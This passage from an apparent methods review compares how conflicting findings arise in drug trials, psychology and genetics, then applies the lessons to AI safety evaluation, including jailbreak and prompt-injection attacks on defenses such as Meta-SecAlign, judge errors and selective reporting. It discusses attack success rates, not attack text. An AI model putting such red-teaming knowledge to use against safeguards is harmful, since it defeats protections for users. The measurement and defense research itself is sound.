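| Olanzapine | Aripiprazole | 794 | 5.0 |
| Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | 1,291 | 8.3 |
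| Risperidone | Quetiapine | 1,953 | 3.2 |
| Risperidone | Ziprasidone | 1,016 | 4.6 |

The circle in the title of the 2006 paper is gone. Olanzapine did better than risperidone, which did better than quetiapine, and olanzapine also did better than quetiapine. The sizes of the differences roughly fit together as well. Olanzapine's lead over risperidone and risperidone's lead over quetiapine add up to 5.1 points, compared with 3.7 when trials compared olanzapine and quetiapine directly. For ziprasidone, the same sum gives 6.5 points, against 8.3 in direct comparisons. Chance could easily explain gaps of this size. (Network meta-analysis, which a later section describes, builds on this kind of check.)

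Leucht and colleagues found a significant effect of sponsorship in only one comparison, clozapine against risperidone, where the effect was about 6 points. Excluding all company-sponsored trials did not change the main results. Some companies published data unfavorable to their own products. For example, aripiprazole's 5-point deficit against olanzapine was based on two trials, both from aripiprazole's manufacturer.

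The abstracts therefore seem to conflict mostly because of what researchers chose to claim. PANSS scores could go against the sponsor's drug, and they were broadly consistent whoever funded the trial, so contradictory conclusions alone do not prove that the measuring instrument is faulty.

Some of the abstracts may not have contradicted each other about symptoms. Olanzapine and risperidone differed only slightly in their effect on symptoms, and Leucht and colleagues doubted that the difference mattered clinically. The drugs differ more in their side effects. Olanzapine causes more weight gain, while risperidone carries a risk of movement problems and raises levels of the hormone prolactin. Two abstracts could both be accurate if one recommended olanzapine for its effect on symptoms and the other recommended risperidone because patients gained less weight.

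The two studies also covered different sets of trials, so comparing them does not cleanly separate the effect of wording from the effect of data. The 2006 review included conference reports and unblinded trials, while the 2009 analysis added later trials and excluded unblinded ones. The test for sponsor effects was also weak because it compared whole trials instead of individual patients, which left few data points.

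Pooling also cannot fix a badly designed trial. Most of the clozapine trials used low doses, and overall the drug was not significantly better than risperidone on the PANSS. In two trials with average doses above 400 mg a day, it was better by 6.6 points. In a trial of ziprasidone against amisulpride, ziprasidone's maker gave amisulpride in low doses and left positive symptoms out of the report, so later analysts cannot include them.

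Research on AI safeguards sometimes resembles the antipsychotic case. The attack and defense papers on Meta-SecAlign reached opposite conclusions but nearly agreed about the fixed template. In the disagreements between jailbreak judges, however, the measurements themselves conflicted, so specifying "attack success rate" as the outcome in advance would not help unless researchers also specified the judge.

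### Trials in which clinicians knew the drug

In a blinded trial, the clinician who rates a patient does not know which drug the patient is taking. This matters for the PANSS because the score depends on the clinician's judgment. The 2009 analysis excluded open trials, which lack this protection, because the team had previously found that such trials favored the sponsor.

Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024) later examined this directly in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, using 155 blinded and 28 open trials. They measured the sponsored drug's average advantage in overall symptoms as an effect size, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The advantage was 0.00 in blinded trials (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.04) and 0.27 in open trials (−0.08 to 0.62).

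Neither the advantage in open trials nor the difference between open and blinded trials was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that open trials are unbiased. The significant differences between drugs in the 2009 analysis ranged from 0.11 to 0.29, so a bias of 0.27 could hide or reverse almost any of them. The difference between open and blinded trials became significant under a statistical model that assumes all the trials estimate the same effect.

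The blinded trials still favored sponsors' drugs slightly on negative symptoms, by 0.05, and more clearly on how many patients needed medication for movement problems. The 0.00 is also an average over many pairs of drugs. If companies with weaker drugs ran many of the trials, an unfair advantage could have made their drugs look only as good as their rivals'.

Leucht, Siafis and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Of their 122 tests for differences between open and blinded trials, 12 had p-values below their significance threshold of 0.1, about as many as chance alone would produce. They still advise researchers who pool trials to check their results by repeating the analysis without the open trials.

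### Published trials and regulators' files

Pooling can also mislead if companies don't publish their unfavorable trials. A company seeking US approval for a drug must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before starting them and give the agency the results. The FDA's files therefore show which outcomes the company planned to measure and which trials were never published in a journal.

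Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, compared these files with journal articles for 24 placebo-controlled trials of eight antipsychotics. Companies had published 20 of the trials. In three of the four unpublished ones, the drug was not significantly better than a placebo. In the fourth, ziprasidone beat the placebo but did worse than haloperidol, an older drug. According to the FDA, 16 of the 24 trials were positive. A reader of the journals would have found 21 trials, all positive. (One company had published a single trial as two.)

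The measured benefit changed much less than this count suggests. The average effect size against a placebo was 0.44 in the FDA's files and 0.48 in the journals, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Turner and other colleagues found a larger gap for antidepressants, with 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. Turner and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller for antipsychotics because they work better, so fewer of their trials fail.

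This supports the idea that the claims were more distorted than the numbers, but only for comparisons with a placebo. Turner and colleagues left comparisons with rival drugs out of their effect sizes, and some of the most serious omissions involved those comparisons. In all four trials of iloperidone, the FDA found evidence that it was significantly less effective than the established drug in the same trial. The journal articles did not mention this. In one trial, the planned comparison with a placebo also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065), but the article's abstract instead reported a significant result for the higher dose alone (p = 0.047).

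The FDA files that Turner and colleagues used mostly cover trials from before a drug's approval, so they leave out many later trials between competing products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) provides a broader test by comparing published trials of the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics under different funders, which controls for some companies having better drugs. A drug's advantage over the other treatment in its trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved, so the results depended on the sponsor, as well as the wording of the abstracts.

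Antidepressants account for most of that result. For antipsychotics alone, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.21. Oostrom's units differ from those of the effect sizes above, so the figures are not directly comparable. The estimate is consistent with no sponsor effect, but also with one as large as the effect for antidepressants, so it doesn't contradict the reassuring 2009 result or give it much support.

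Oostrom attributes most of the overall effect to unpublished trials. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that were available reduced the effect by 20%, and it fell by 50% to 90% under stronger assumptions about how many others existed. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' characteristics explained almost none of the effect, although that estimate was imprecise. This is some evidence that the design problems Heres and colleagues listed were not the main cause, but Oostrom could not observe every feature of a trial.

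The link between sponsorship and results may be stronger for other drugs. Bero and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, studied company-sponsored trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. When the tested drug's maker paid for the trial, the odds of a significant result favoring the drug were about 20 times higher, and the odds of a conclusion favoring it were about 35 times higher. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the lower ends of their confidence intervals are still about 4 and 7.

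From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Oostrom estimated the sponsor effect at about 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then and 0.07 in later ones. Other rules and habits changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But registration lets outsiders see which trials are missing, whereas they cannot see which attacks on AI systems a research team tried and left out of its paper.

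## Psychology and genetics studies with opposite findings

Studies of the same question can contradict each other even when no sponsor is involved and researchers publish every result. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) had independent teams of psychologists design studies of the same five questions, and ran all the designs on people from the same pool. For four of the questions, different teams' designs produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

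### Sixty-four designs for five questions

Each question came from an unpublished study that had supported a hypothesis, for example that negotiators who open with an extreme offer lose the other side's trust. Fifteen teams took part, and each hypothesis had 12 or 13 sets of materials, including the original, for 64 sets in total. The materials were short online surveys, including any text participants read before answering. Landy and colleagues gave the teams a neutral version of each hypothesis to discourage them from building a study that could only confirm it. For negotiation, they asked whether extreme offers led to more trust, less trust or the same amount.

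About 7,500 people completed the first round. Landy and colleagues then repeated the whole project with about 7,500 people recruited through a different survey company. In both rounds, they randomly assigned each person one set of materials per question.

| Hypothesis | Average effect, both rounds | Variation between designs due to chance, first round |
|---|---|---|
| People say they have automatic prejudices | 0.00 | 1% |
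| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 0.82 | 2% |
| People who work without needing the money earn moral praise | 0.29 | 6% |
| Doping seems worse if it breaks a league's rules than if it breaks the law | 0.05 | 12% |
| People who judge actions by moral rules, not consequences, are happier | 0.08 | 24% |

(Effects are in standard deviations. The last one is converted from a correlation of 0.04.)

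Landy and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported only the second and third hypotheses. In the replication, different designs produced significant effects in opposite directions for three of the five questions.

### Why the materials must explain the differences

Landy and colleagues analyzed the results with a standard model. If y_i is the effect measured with team i's materials, then

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i,

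where μ is the average true effect across all designs, u_i is the amount by which the true effect under team i's design differs from that average, and e_i is sampling error, the luck of which people happened to take part. In most published research, a reader sees only y_i and cannot separate the three parts. Differences between populations can also affect y_i, and journals may have turned down studies with other results.

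The project removed or measured each of these complications. It randomly assigned participants to materials, so no team's materials went to systematically different people. Landy and colleagues had committed to publishing all 64 results, so none were missing. They could also estimate the size of e_i from the number of participants. With about 300 people in each experimental condition, the standard error of an effect is about 0.08, and chance alone would typically spread a dozen results over a range of about 0.27. The narrowest range for any hypothesis was more than twice as wide, from −0.37 to 0.26.

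Each set of materials also gave fairly stable results. The 64 effects in the first round correlated at 0.92 with the same effects in the second, although 13 changed direction and the second-round effects tended to be smaller. In psychological testing terms, the individual measurements were reliable, but measurements that were supposed to capture the same thing gave different results.

Repeating a study with its original materials would not have revealed this problem. When Landy and colleagues combined both rounds, all five original effects reappeared with the original materials, including the three that failed to hold up across the other designs. For the first hypothesis, they suspect the wording was partly responsible. The original survey asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings they didn't necessarily agree with, which is easy to say yes to. Other teams asked differently,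 and on average people neither agreed nor disagreed.

Poor workmanship does not seem to explain the disagreement. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to rate the materials, and dropping the 18 lowest-rated sets changed the results little. No team consistently got larger effects than the others. The same scientists also predicted each result from the materials alone, and their average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the actual effects. They could also partly predict which designs would give larger effects for the same hypothesis. A researcher who wanted a particular answer might therefore be able to make it more likely by choosing the right materials, without altering any data.

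The project covered only five hypotheses, so its results do not show how often designs conflict in psychology generally. It may also have understated the conflict, because the teams came from the organizers' professional networks and every study had to fit into a five-minute online survey, which left less room for designs to differ.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues avoided the first of these limits by openly inviting teams to submit designs and choosing among those teams at random. Forty-five teams each designed an experiment to test whether competition affects moral behavior, and 18,123 people took part. The average effect was slightly negative (−0.085). At the usual 5% threshold, eight designs found that competition made behavior worse, two found that it made behavior better, and 35 found no significant effect. The true effects varied between designs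 with a standard deviation of 0.185, larger than the typical standard error of a single experiment. The standard deviation was still 0.169 when Huber and colleagues analyzed all the experiments in the same way, so the teams' choices of statistical method were not the main cause of the variation.

### How materials resemble attacks and judges

The teams' materials determined both what participants faced, as an attack does for a model, and how their responses were scored, as a judge does. AI safety researchers usually separate these two functions. Each team in Landy and colleagues' project chose both, so the results do not show which choice mattered more. Landy and colleagues suggest that future projects could fix the outcome measure and vary only the rest. Jailbreak researchers can easily vary only the outcome measure by having several judges score the same stored responses, as Huang and colleagues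 did for *JailMeter*.

Different materials can also change what a study estimates. In Huber and colleagues' project, 23 designs measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity and nine measured generosity to other participants. If competition made people cheat more but not give less to charity, two studies could report different findings about "moral behavior" and both be right. Two jailbreak evaluations can likewise report different results and both be right if their judges define success differently.

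The comparison does not extend to combining the results. Averaging over many reasonable study designs is a sensible way to answer a general question about trust or morality, but the average result across attacks is a poor measure of how a defense would fare against someone who can pick the best attack.

### Many analysts with the same data

Other projects have kept the data the same and varied only the analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used records of 2,053 soccer players to test whether referees are more likely to send off players with darker skin by giving them a red card. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where a value above 1 means that darker-skinned players had higher odds of a red card. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for darker-skinned players, and nine found no significant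 effect.

No team collected new data or designed a new measure, so these differences came from choices such as which other factors to adjust for. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of those factors. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work accounted for the spread. All the teams analyzed the same players and referees, so any quirk of that sample would have affected every team. Agreement among the teams would have shown that the answer did not depend on the method of analysis, but not that it was true of soccer in general.

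Results varied even more in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, in which Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data. The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organizers recorded each team's choices, but these explained very little of the variation.

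In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data contained six measures of support for social policies, in areas such as pensions, health care and housing. Immigration might reduce support for one policy and increase it for another. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that hypotheses should be specified carefully, but say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science rather than find the best test. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point weakens the spread in results as evidence about the effect of analysis choices alone. But it doesn't help readers much if ordinary papers also describe tests of different outcomes as tests of one hypothesis.

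Analysts sometimes agree more than this. In the brain-imaging study *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, at least 80% of 38 groups of analysts reached the same conclusion on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset.

### How much each choice adds to uncertainty

To compare these sources of variation, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reanalyzed earlier projects that had varied only the population, only the design or only the analysis. Let σ be the standard error of one study and τ the standard deviation of the true effects. They calculated

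H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²),

the number by which a researcher should multiply a study's standard error to allow for the variation. If H is 1, the usual standard error is enough.

| What varied | Estimates | Median H |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 |
| Design | 11 | 3.36 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 |

The last two medians are rough because 10 of the 11 design estimates come from Landy and colleagues' two rounds, and the analysis estimates come from only three papers. The analysis estimate for the red-card study fell from 12.69 to 2.72 when Holzmeister and colleagues removed two outliers. H also rises with sample size, because a larger study has a smaller σ. The figure for populations may be low partly because most of the samples came from rich Western countries and so lacked variety.

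Even a much smaller H than 3.36 would make a single study far less informative. Suppose that 30% of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and that a study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability that a significant finding is true is then

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 88.5%.

Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that with an H of 2, the finding has a 49.2% probability of holding for the average design, population and analysis. The study may have been right about its own materials, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the hypothesis is true in general.

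### Early findings that swing between extremes

All of these projects reported every result. Journals are usually more selective, and this publication bias can create contradictions even if everyone uses the same valid instrument. If journals had printed only the significant results from Huber and colleagues' 45 experiments, readers would have seen eight studies in which competition harmed moral behavior, two in which it had the opposite effect, and none of the 35 with no clear effect.

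In 2005, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos described a related pattern in genetic association studies, which check whether a version of a gene is more common among people with a disease than among those without it. They found that the most extreme and contradictory results on a question often appeared early, and more moderate ones followed. They called this the Proteus phenomenon, after a Greek god who could change his appearance. They argued that a striking first claim is attractive to journals, and that a striking contradiction is also attractive once the first claim is in print. Genetics is especially prone to this because researchers can often test a published claim quickly on samples they already have.

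A simple calculation shows how selection can produce the swing. Suppose that a gene has no effect on a disease, and that each study gives an unbiased estimate of the effect with a standard error of 1. Journals accept the first study only if it is significant, meaning that its estimate is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The average size of the estimates that pass is

φ(1.96) / (1 − Φ(1.96)) = 2.34,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. Say the first published estimate is +2.34. Journals now want a contradiction, so they accept the next study only if it differs significantly from the first. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of √2, so in practice the second must be below

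2.34 − 1.96 × √2 = −0.43.

About a third of honest replications will meet this condition by chance, and their average estimate is −1.09. Readers therefore see a gene that seems to raise the risk of a disease and then to lower it, even though the gene has no effect and neither laboratory made a mistake.

Real journals are less strict. In 2011, Thomas Pfeiffer, Lars Bertram and Ioannidis estimated the strength of selection from 1,167 published results on 102 genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease. For the first study of a marker, a nonsignificant result was only 44% as likely to be published as a significant one. For replications the figure was 84%, though the confidence interval included 100%. Early replications also showed a bias against the original finding. A nonsignificant result that pointed the same way as the first study was 73% as likely to be published as one that pointed the other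 way.

These figures imply a milder distortion than the calculation above. If a marker has no effect, half of all nonsignificant replications should support the original claim and half should oppose it. If the supporting ones are 73% as likely to be published as the opposing ones, about 58% of those published would oppose the claim. That is enough to bias a summary of the early literature, but it would not by itself produce the dramatic reversals that gave the phenomenon its name.

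Publication bias may affect attack and defense papers too, since breaking a well-known defense makes a more interesting paper than trying and failing. An extreme result in genetics is often partly luck and shrinks when someone repeats the study with more people, but a confirmed attack does not become weaker because other teams failed. Publication bias is more misleading when researchers use published attacks to estimate how often attacks in general succeed, because the failed attempts are missing.

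### Whether selective publication can be efficient

Joost de Winter and Riender Happee defended selective publication in a 2013 simulation study. In their simulation, journals published a study only if its result differed significantly from the average of everything published so far. The published findings alternated and replicated poorly, as in the Proteus phenomenon. But each new paper corrected the average by a large amount, so it took fewer papers to reach an accurate estimate than if journals had published everything. The researchers concluded that leaving some results unpublished could benefit science, as long as researchers keep correcting one another.

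Marcel van Assen and colleagues replied in 2014 that publishing everything was more effective in the same scenario, and that its advantage was even clearer when the true effect was zero. Much depends on which savings and losses one counts. Selective publication saves journal space and readers' time, but the unpublished studies still use money and participants. In the genetics example, journals would reject 95% of first studies and about two-thirds of replications, losing all the information in them. Saving journal space is also a weak reason to discard data now that papers appear online, where space is cheap.

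The simulation also assumes that researchers will keep testing a published claim and that journals will publish corrections. If researchers lose interest after the first paper, an exaggerated estimate may go uncorrected for years.

### Journals that accept studies before the results

A Registered Report prevents journals from selecting studies by their results. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as they follow the plan. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The data supported it in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

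A 96% share of positive results is implausibly high unless the results were selected. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, a common target, would support only about 80% of them. But the gap between 96% and the 44% for Registered Reports does not measure publication bias alone. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers may undertake because they doubt the original finding. Among the rest, 50% of results were positive, still far below 96%. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier ideas because they know that a negative result will not prevent publication.

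Registered Reports do not stop results from depending on the choice of study design. A journal can approve one reasonable set of materials and publish the result faithfully, even though another reasonable set would have produced the opposite result. For important questions, Landy and colleagues recommend having several laboratories design their own tests. This takes a lot of effort, which they acknowledge could instead provide initial evidence on many more ideas. They think it is most worthwhile for well-established findings that rest on a single method.

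## What the cases share and what a conflict proves

In the eight cases, studies disagreed sharply about the same safeguard, but for different reasons. The cases therefore only partly support the conclusion that such a disagreement means one of the studies, or the benchmark they share, doesn't measure safety. The table gives one conflict from each case.

| Case | What conflicted | Why | What resolved it |
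|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under one attack and 30% under another | The first attack could not find the classifier's weaknesses | An attack with a usable gradient |
| Language model defenses | Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 2% or 96% of the time | One team used a fixed template, the other a search | Running both attacks on the same model |
| Judges | An attack had 144, 94 or 4 successes in 150 cases | Some judges counted translations as harmful answers | Reading the responses, though nobody labeled them all |
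| Attempt budgets | One attack scored 89% and its rival 31% | The first had 392 responses per request, the second had one | Working out what each rate counted |
| Guardrails | WildGuard produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of refusals | The tests gave it different text to read | Counting its blocks separately |
| Shared protocols | With PromptGuard, the LAA attack succeeded 0% or 69% of the time | Unknown | Unresolved, though a later test favors 0% |
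| Drug trials | Three drugs beat one another in a circle | Abstracts favored the sponsor's drug | Pooling one outcome, fixed in advance |
| Psychology | Studies of one question found opposite effects | Teams used different materials | Random assignment, which identified the cause |

Repeating one side's test settled none of these conflicts. Athalye and colleagues did this for thermometer encoding and Landy and colleagues did it for the psychology studies. Both got the original results again. Researchers usually made progress by changing one part of a test while keeping the rest fixed, or by re-examining the stored responses. The PromptGuard conflict remains open because the two benchmarks differ in too many ways.

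### Six causes of conflicting results

The simplest cause of a conflict is that the two studies estimate different quantities, as with the 89% and 31% in the table. Even when they estimate the same quantity, judge error can make their results differ. For example, a judge whose error rates differ between two equally safe systems can score them 60% and 46%.

Unequal effort in searching for attacks is common in defense papers. A low attack success rate may mean that the defense works or that the testers stopped too soon. In other cases the overall result is right but is credited to the wrong component, such as a guardrail that blocked nothing while the model refused by itself. Selective claims can create a conflict even when the data mostly agree, as in the antipsychotic trials.

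The last cause is real change in models over time. The TAP attack had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o and never worked on GPT-5.1, and both results can be correct. Changes are harder to notice when a company runs the model on its own servers. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, that the company can change the model, its instructions or its filters without changing the product's name. Two teams could therefore test "the same" model a month apart and get different results without either making a mistake.

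### From a conflict to an invalid measurement

The argument that a conflict reveals an invalid measurement has three premises:

1. Both papers offer their results as evidence about the same property, such as how robust a defense is.
2. Both teams did their work competently.
3. The property cannot be nearly perfect and nearly absent at the same time.

If all three are true, at least one of the numbers does not measure the property, but this argument alone doesn't show which. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about judges, whose mistakes nobody can identify without independent labels for individual responses. A misleading number also doesn't prove that the benchmark is flawed. AgentDojo supplied the tasks and scoring for both the 2% and the 96%, so if the 2% is misleading, the problem is the choice of attack.

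Whether the first premise holds depends on how broadly the papers word their claims. If a paper presents the 2% only as the success rate of one template, the two papers are about different things and the argument fails. If it presents the 2% as evidence that an agent is safe from prompt injection, the premise holds, and the conflict shows that the template's success rate doesn't measure that kind of safety. The number's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Readers often can't tell which claim that is, because papers frequently define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code, as Chouldechova and colleagues found.

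The second premise is ambiguous. Competence could mean carrying out the planned test correctly, and most of the work meets that standard. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks under matching conditions, the average success rate nearly matched the published one. But competence could also mean choosing a test that would have revealed a weakness. Many defense papers fail to meet that standard, and in that sense the conflict shows that they tested badly. Under either meaning, the low attack success rates they report are poor evidence of robustness.

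The third premise is sometimes false. A model that rarely gives a harmful answer to a single request can still be almost certain to give one to someone who asks hundreds of times. The premise is also false if the model changed between the tests, or if a defense is strong against some attacks and weak against others.

### Which causes are failures of construct validity

Judge error is the clearest failure of construct validity among the six causes. Keyword matching measures the absence of refusal phrases, and repeating it does not make it measure harmful help. Unequal effort is also a failure of construct validity when a paper presents a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness, because the rate then partly measures how hard the testers tried. It is not one if the paper claims only to have stopped the attacks it names.

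When refusals are credited to the wrong component, the total number of refusals may still be valid. WildGuard blocked none of the requests presented as images, but the total was still accurate for the whole system and invalid only as a measure of WildGuard. When testers give a guardrail the original request instead of the disguised version used in the attack, however, even the total is invalid as a measure of safety in use.

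The other three causes are not failures of construct validity in themselves. Results with different estimands cannot be meaningfully compared, but each may be accurate for its own estimand. Selective claims are a fault in reporting, and the rating scale in the antipsychotic trials worked well enough once researchers pooled the scores. A valid test should detect a real change in a model, and the mistake is to cite the old result as if it described the new model.

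### New attacks as ordinary progress

The argument might seem odd to someone who works in computer security, where new attacks beat old defenses all the time. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A system with no known flaws may have one that nobody has found, so the claim that a defense is sufficient is always open to correction. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should advance through counterexamples, and compares this to Karl Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics. On this view, a defense paper makes a conjecture and an attack paper refutes it, and both teams may have measured well.

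That is a fair description when an attack relies on an idea nobody had when the defenders ran their tests. But many of the breaks in the earlier cases used known ideas. Nasr and colleagues say they did not propose a fundamentally new attack, and existing ideas were enough when applied carefully to each defense. Tramèr and colleagues broke ensemble diversity, an image defense, mostly by giving the original attack larger steps and more of them. The defenders could have found these weaknesses themselves, so the low attack success rates they reported were due to weak testing as well as the limits of knowledge at the time.

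Herley's argument also limits what attack papers can claim. A prediction that a defense will eventually fail is unfalsifiable unless it gives a deadline, because no number of years without a break rules out a later one. Herley says he had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. He also distinguishes what attackers can do from what they will do. The 96% result shows that a well-resourced search can defeat Meta-SecAlign in most of the cases tested, but it does not show how often criminals will hijack agents that use it.

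Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can prove that an existing safeguard is unnecessary. Evidence of this kind, such as a new attack, can therefore only lead defenders to add more safeguards. Extra safeguards have drawbacks, such as the over-refusal that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured when they combined seven of them.

### Attacks that only show a failure is possible

An attack paper may be an existence proof, which shows that an attack can succeed but doesn't measure how often. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt existence proofs from their conditions for comparing rates, and Ulurmak and Kurban explain why benchmarks differ from open-ended red teaming. A benchmark draws its tests from a declared set, so it can estimate how often attacks succeed on that set. In open-ended red teaming, people look for failures by any means and change their methods as they learn. This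 is a better way to discover problems, but it can't show how common they are. A benchmark result of 0% and a successful red-team attack do not conflict as measurements, because only the first is a rate.

Maple and colleagues describe typical headlines such as "88% ASR on Vicuna" and note that later papers often treat these figures as representative baselines. Using such a percentage to rank attacks is a measurement, so the attacks must be tested under comparable conditions.

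An existence proof also needs some validity, because the failure it demonstrates must be real. If a model only translated a harmful request back into English, thousands of such responses would not show that it gives harmful help. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

### When no single robustness number exists

The argument from conflict also assumes that a defense or model has a certain amount of robustness for different tests to measure. That would be roughly true if every attack had a fixed strength and every model a fixed weakness. The success rate of attack a on model m would then be

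s(a, m) = μ + α_a + β_m,

where μ is an overall average, α_a depends only on the attack, and β_m depends only on the model. The gap between any two attacks would be the same on every model.

The results from Fang and colleagues do not fit this pattern. They compared attacks that generate several prompts and keep the best with attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's replies. On GPT-5.1, the first type succeeded 50.9% of the time and the second 26.8%. On GPT-4, the second type did better, succeeding 71.5% of the time compared with 45.0% for the first.

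These averages cover only five attacks of the first type and six of the second. Two of the five are versions of one attack, JAIL-CON, and succeeded 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 24%, so the first type's lead on GPT-5.1 depends on one unusual design. This weakens any conclusion about types of attack, but adds to the evidence that success depends on the particular pairing of attack and model.

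Fang and colleagues conclude that a single robustness score can hide large areas of vulnerability. GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. Its worst-case success rate is still a single number, because any set of rates has a maximum, and it was at least 94% under that test's conditions. The third premise therefore holds if the property is worst-case success against a stated set of attacks, but not if it is robustness in general.

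The choice of attack can determine the conclusion on a well-defended model, but it matters less on a poorly defended one. All 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a researcher could have picked any of them and found the model vulnerable.

### Why agreement is not enough

Two papers that agree may both be wrong. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy and honesty ratings seem to have agreed largely because they shared a method.

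Attack and defense papers often share methods too. Two teams got nearly the same result for Meta-SecAlign when both used the AgentDojo template, although Meta-SecAlign was easy to break with a search. A shared judge could be just as misleading. If an attack team and a defense team both used the weakest judge in Gao's comparison on a model that answered every harmful request, both would report an ASR of about 6%.

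Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten language models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when a correct analysis did not.

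*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, so the nine judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The judges were not scoring jailbreaks, since their answer options included "contradiction", but a panel that scores jailbreaks could have the same weakness.

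Judges can also share a bias, which averaging does not remove. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language models judged whether medical AI systems had responded appropriately when information was missing. A clinician approved 52% of 50 responses, and the models approved between 14 and 32 percentage points more. This clinician was the stricter of the clinicians in the study, which makes the gap look larger, but all four models erred toward leniency by that clinician's standard.

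Campbell and Fiske add that a test is suspect if it agrees too closely with tests of something else. A low ASR should not simply mean that a model is incapable, as it may have for the small Llama model in *DefenseComposer*. A second team could confirm that model's ASR of 0% and still learn little about its safety.

### What each side leaves out

Researchers and companies both have reasons to publish selectively. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that journals and conferences favor new attacks that work, so failed attacks, unsuccessful replications and the amount of tuning an attack needed may go unreported. Companies have the opposite incentive, so their safety reports may emphasize the defenses they tested and omit attacks they never ran or results they find difficult to disclose. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that neither attack papers nor company reports are an "unbiased census".

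Selection of this kind could produce an extreme conflict without any errors. The 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues ran on GPT-5.1 had an average success rate of 29.5%. If attack papers reported only three of the most successful, with rates of 94%, 90% and 78%, their average would be 87%. If a company reported only the six that never worked, its average would be 0%. All nine results would come from the same test with the same judge.

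Ulurmak and Kurban do not estimate how strong the selection is, but they offer some evidence of gaps in reporting. Of the ten well-known models they checked for public safety figures, seven had a directly reported attack success rate for a single attempt, and only two had one for 100 attempts. One of the two was Claude Opus 4.5. Its robustness scores imply success rates of about 5% with one attempt and 63% with 100, although the two figures may come from different tests. The missing figures are therefore likely to look worse than the reported ones. This doesn't prove that companies are hiding them, because testing with 100 attempts also costs more.

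Selective reporting in attack papers can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Maple and colleagues found differences between versions of the same attack. Because of these differences, if a paper reports only its best version, the headline figure can be too high as a description of the attack in general and too low as an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Access to models is also uneven. Outsiders can alter an open model or inspect its internal workings, but they can't do either with a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a longer list of known failures may only mean that a model was easier to test.

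## Checks that compare attack papers with defense papers

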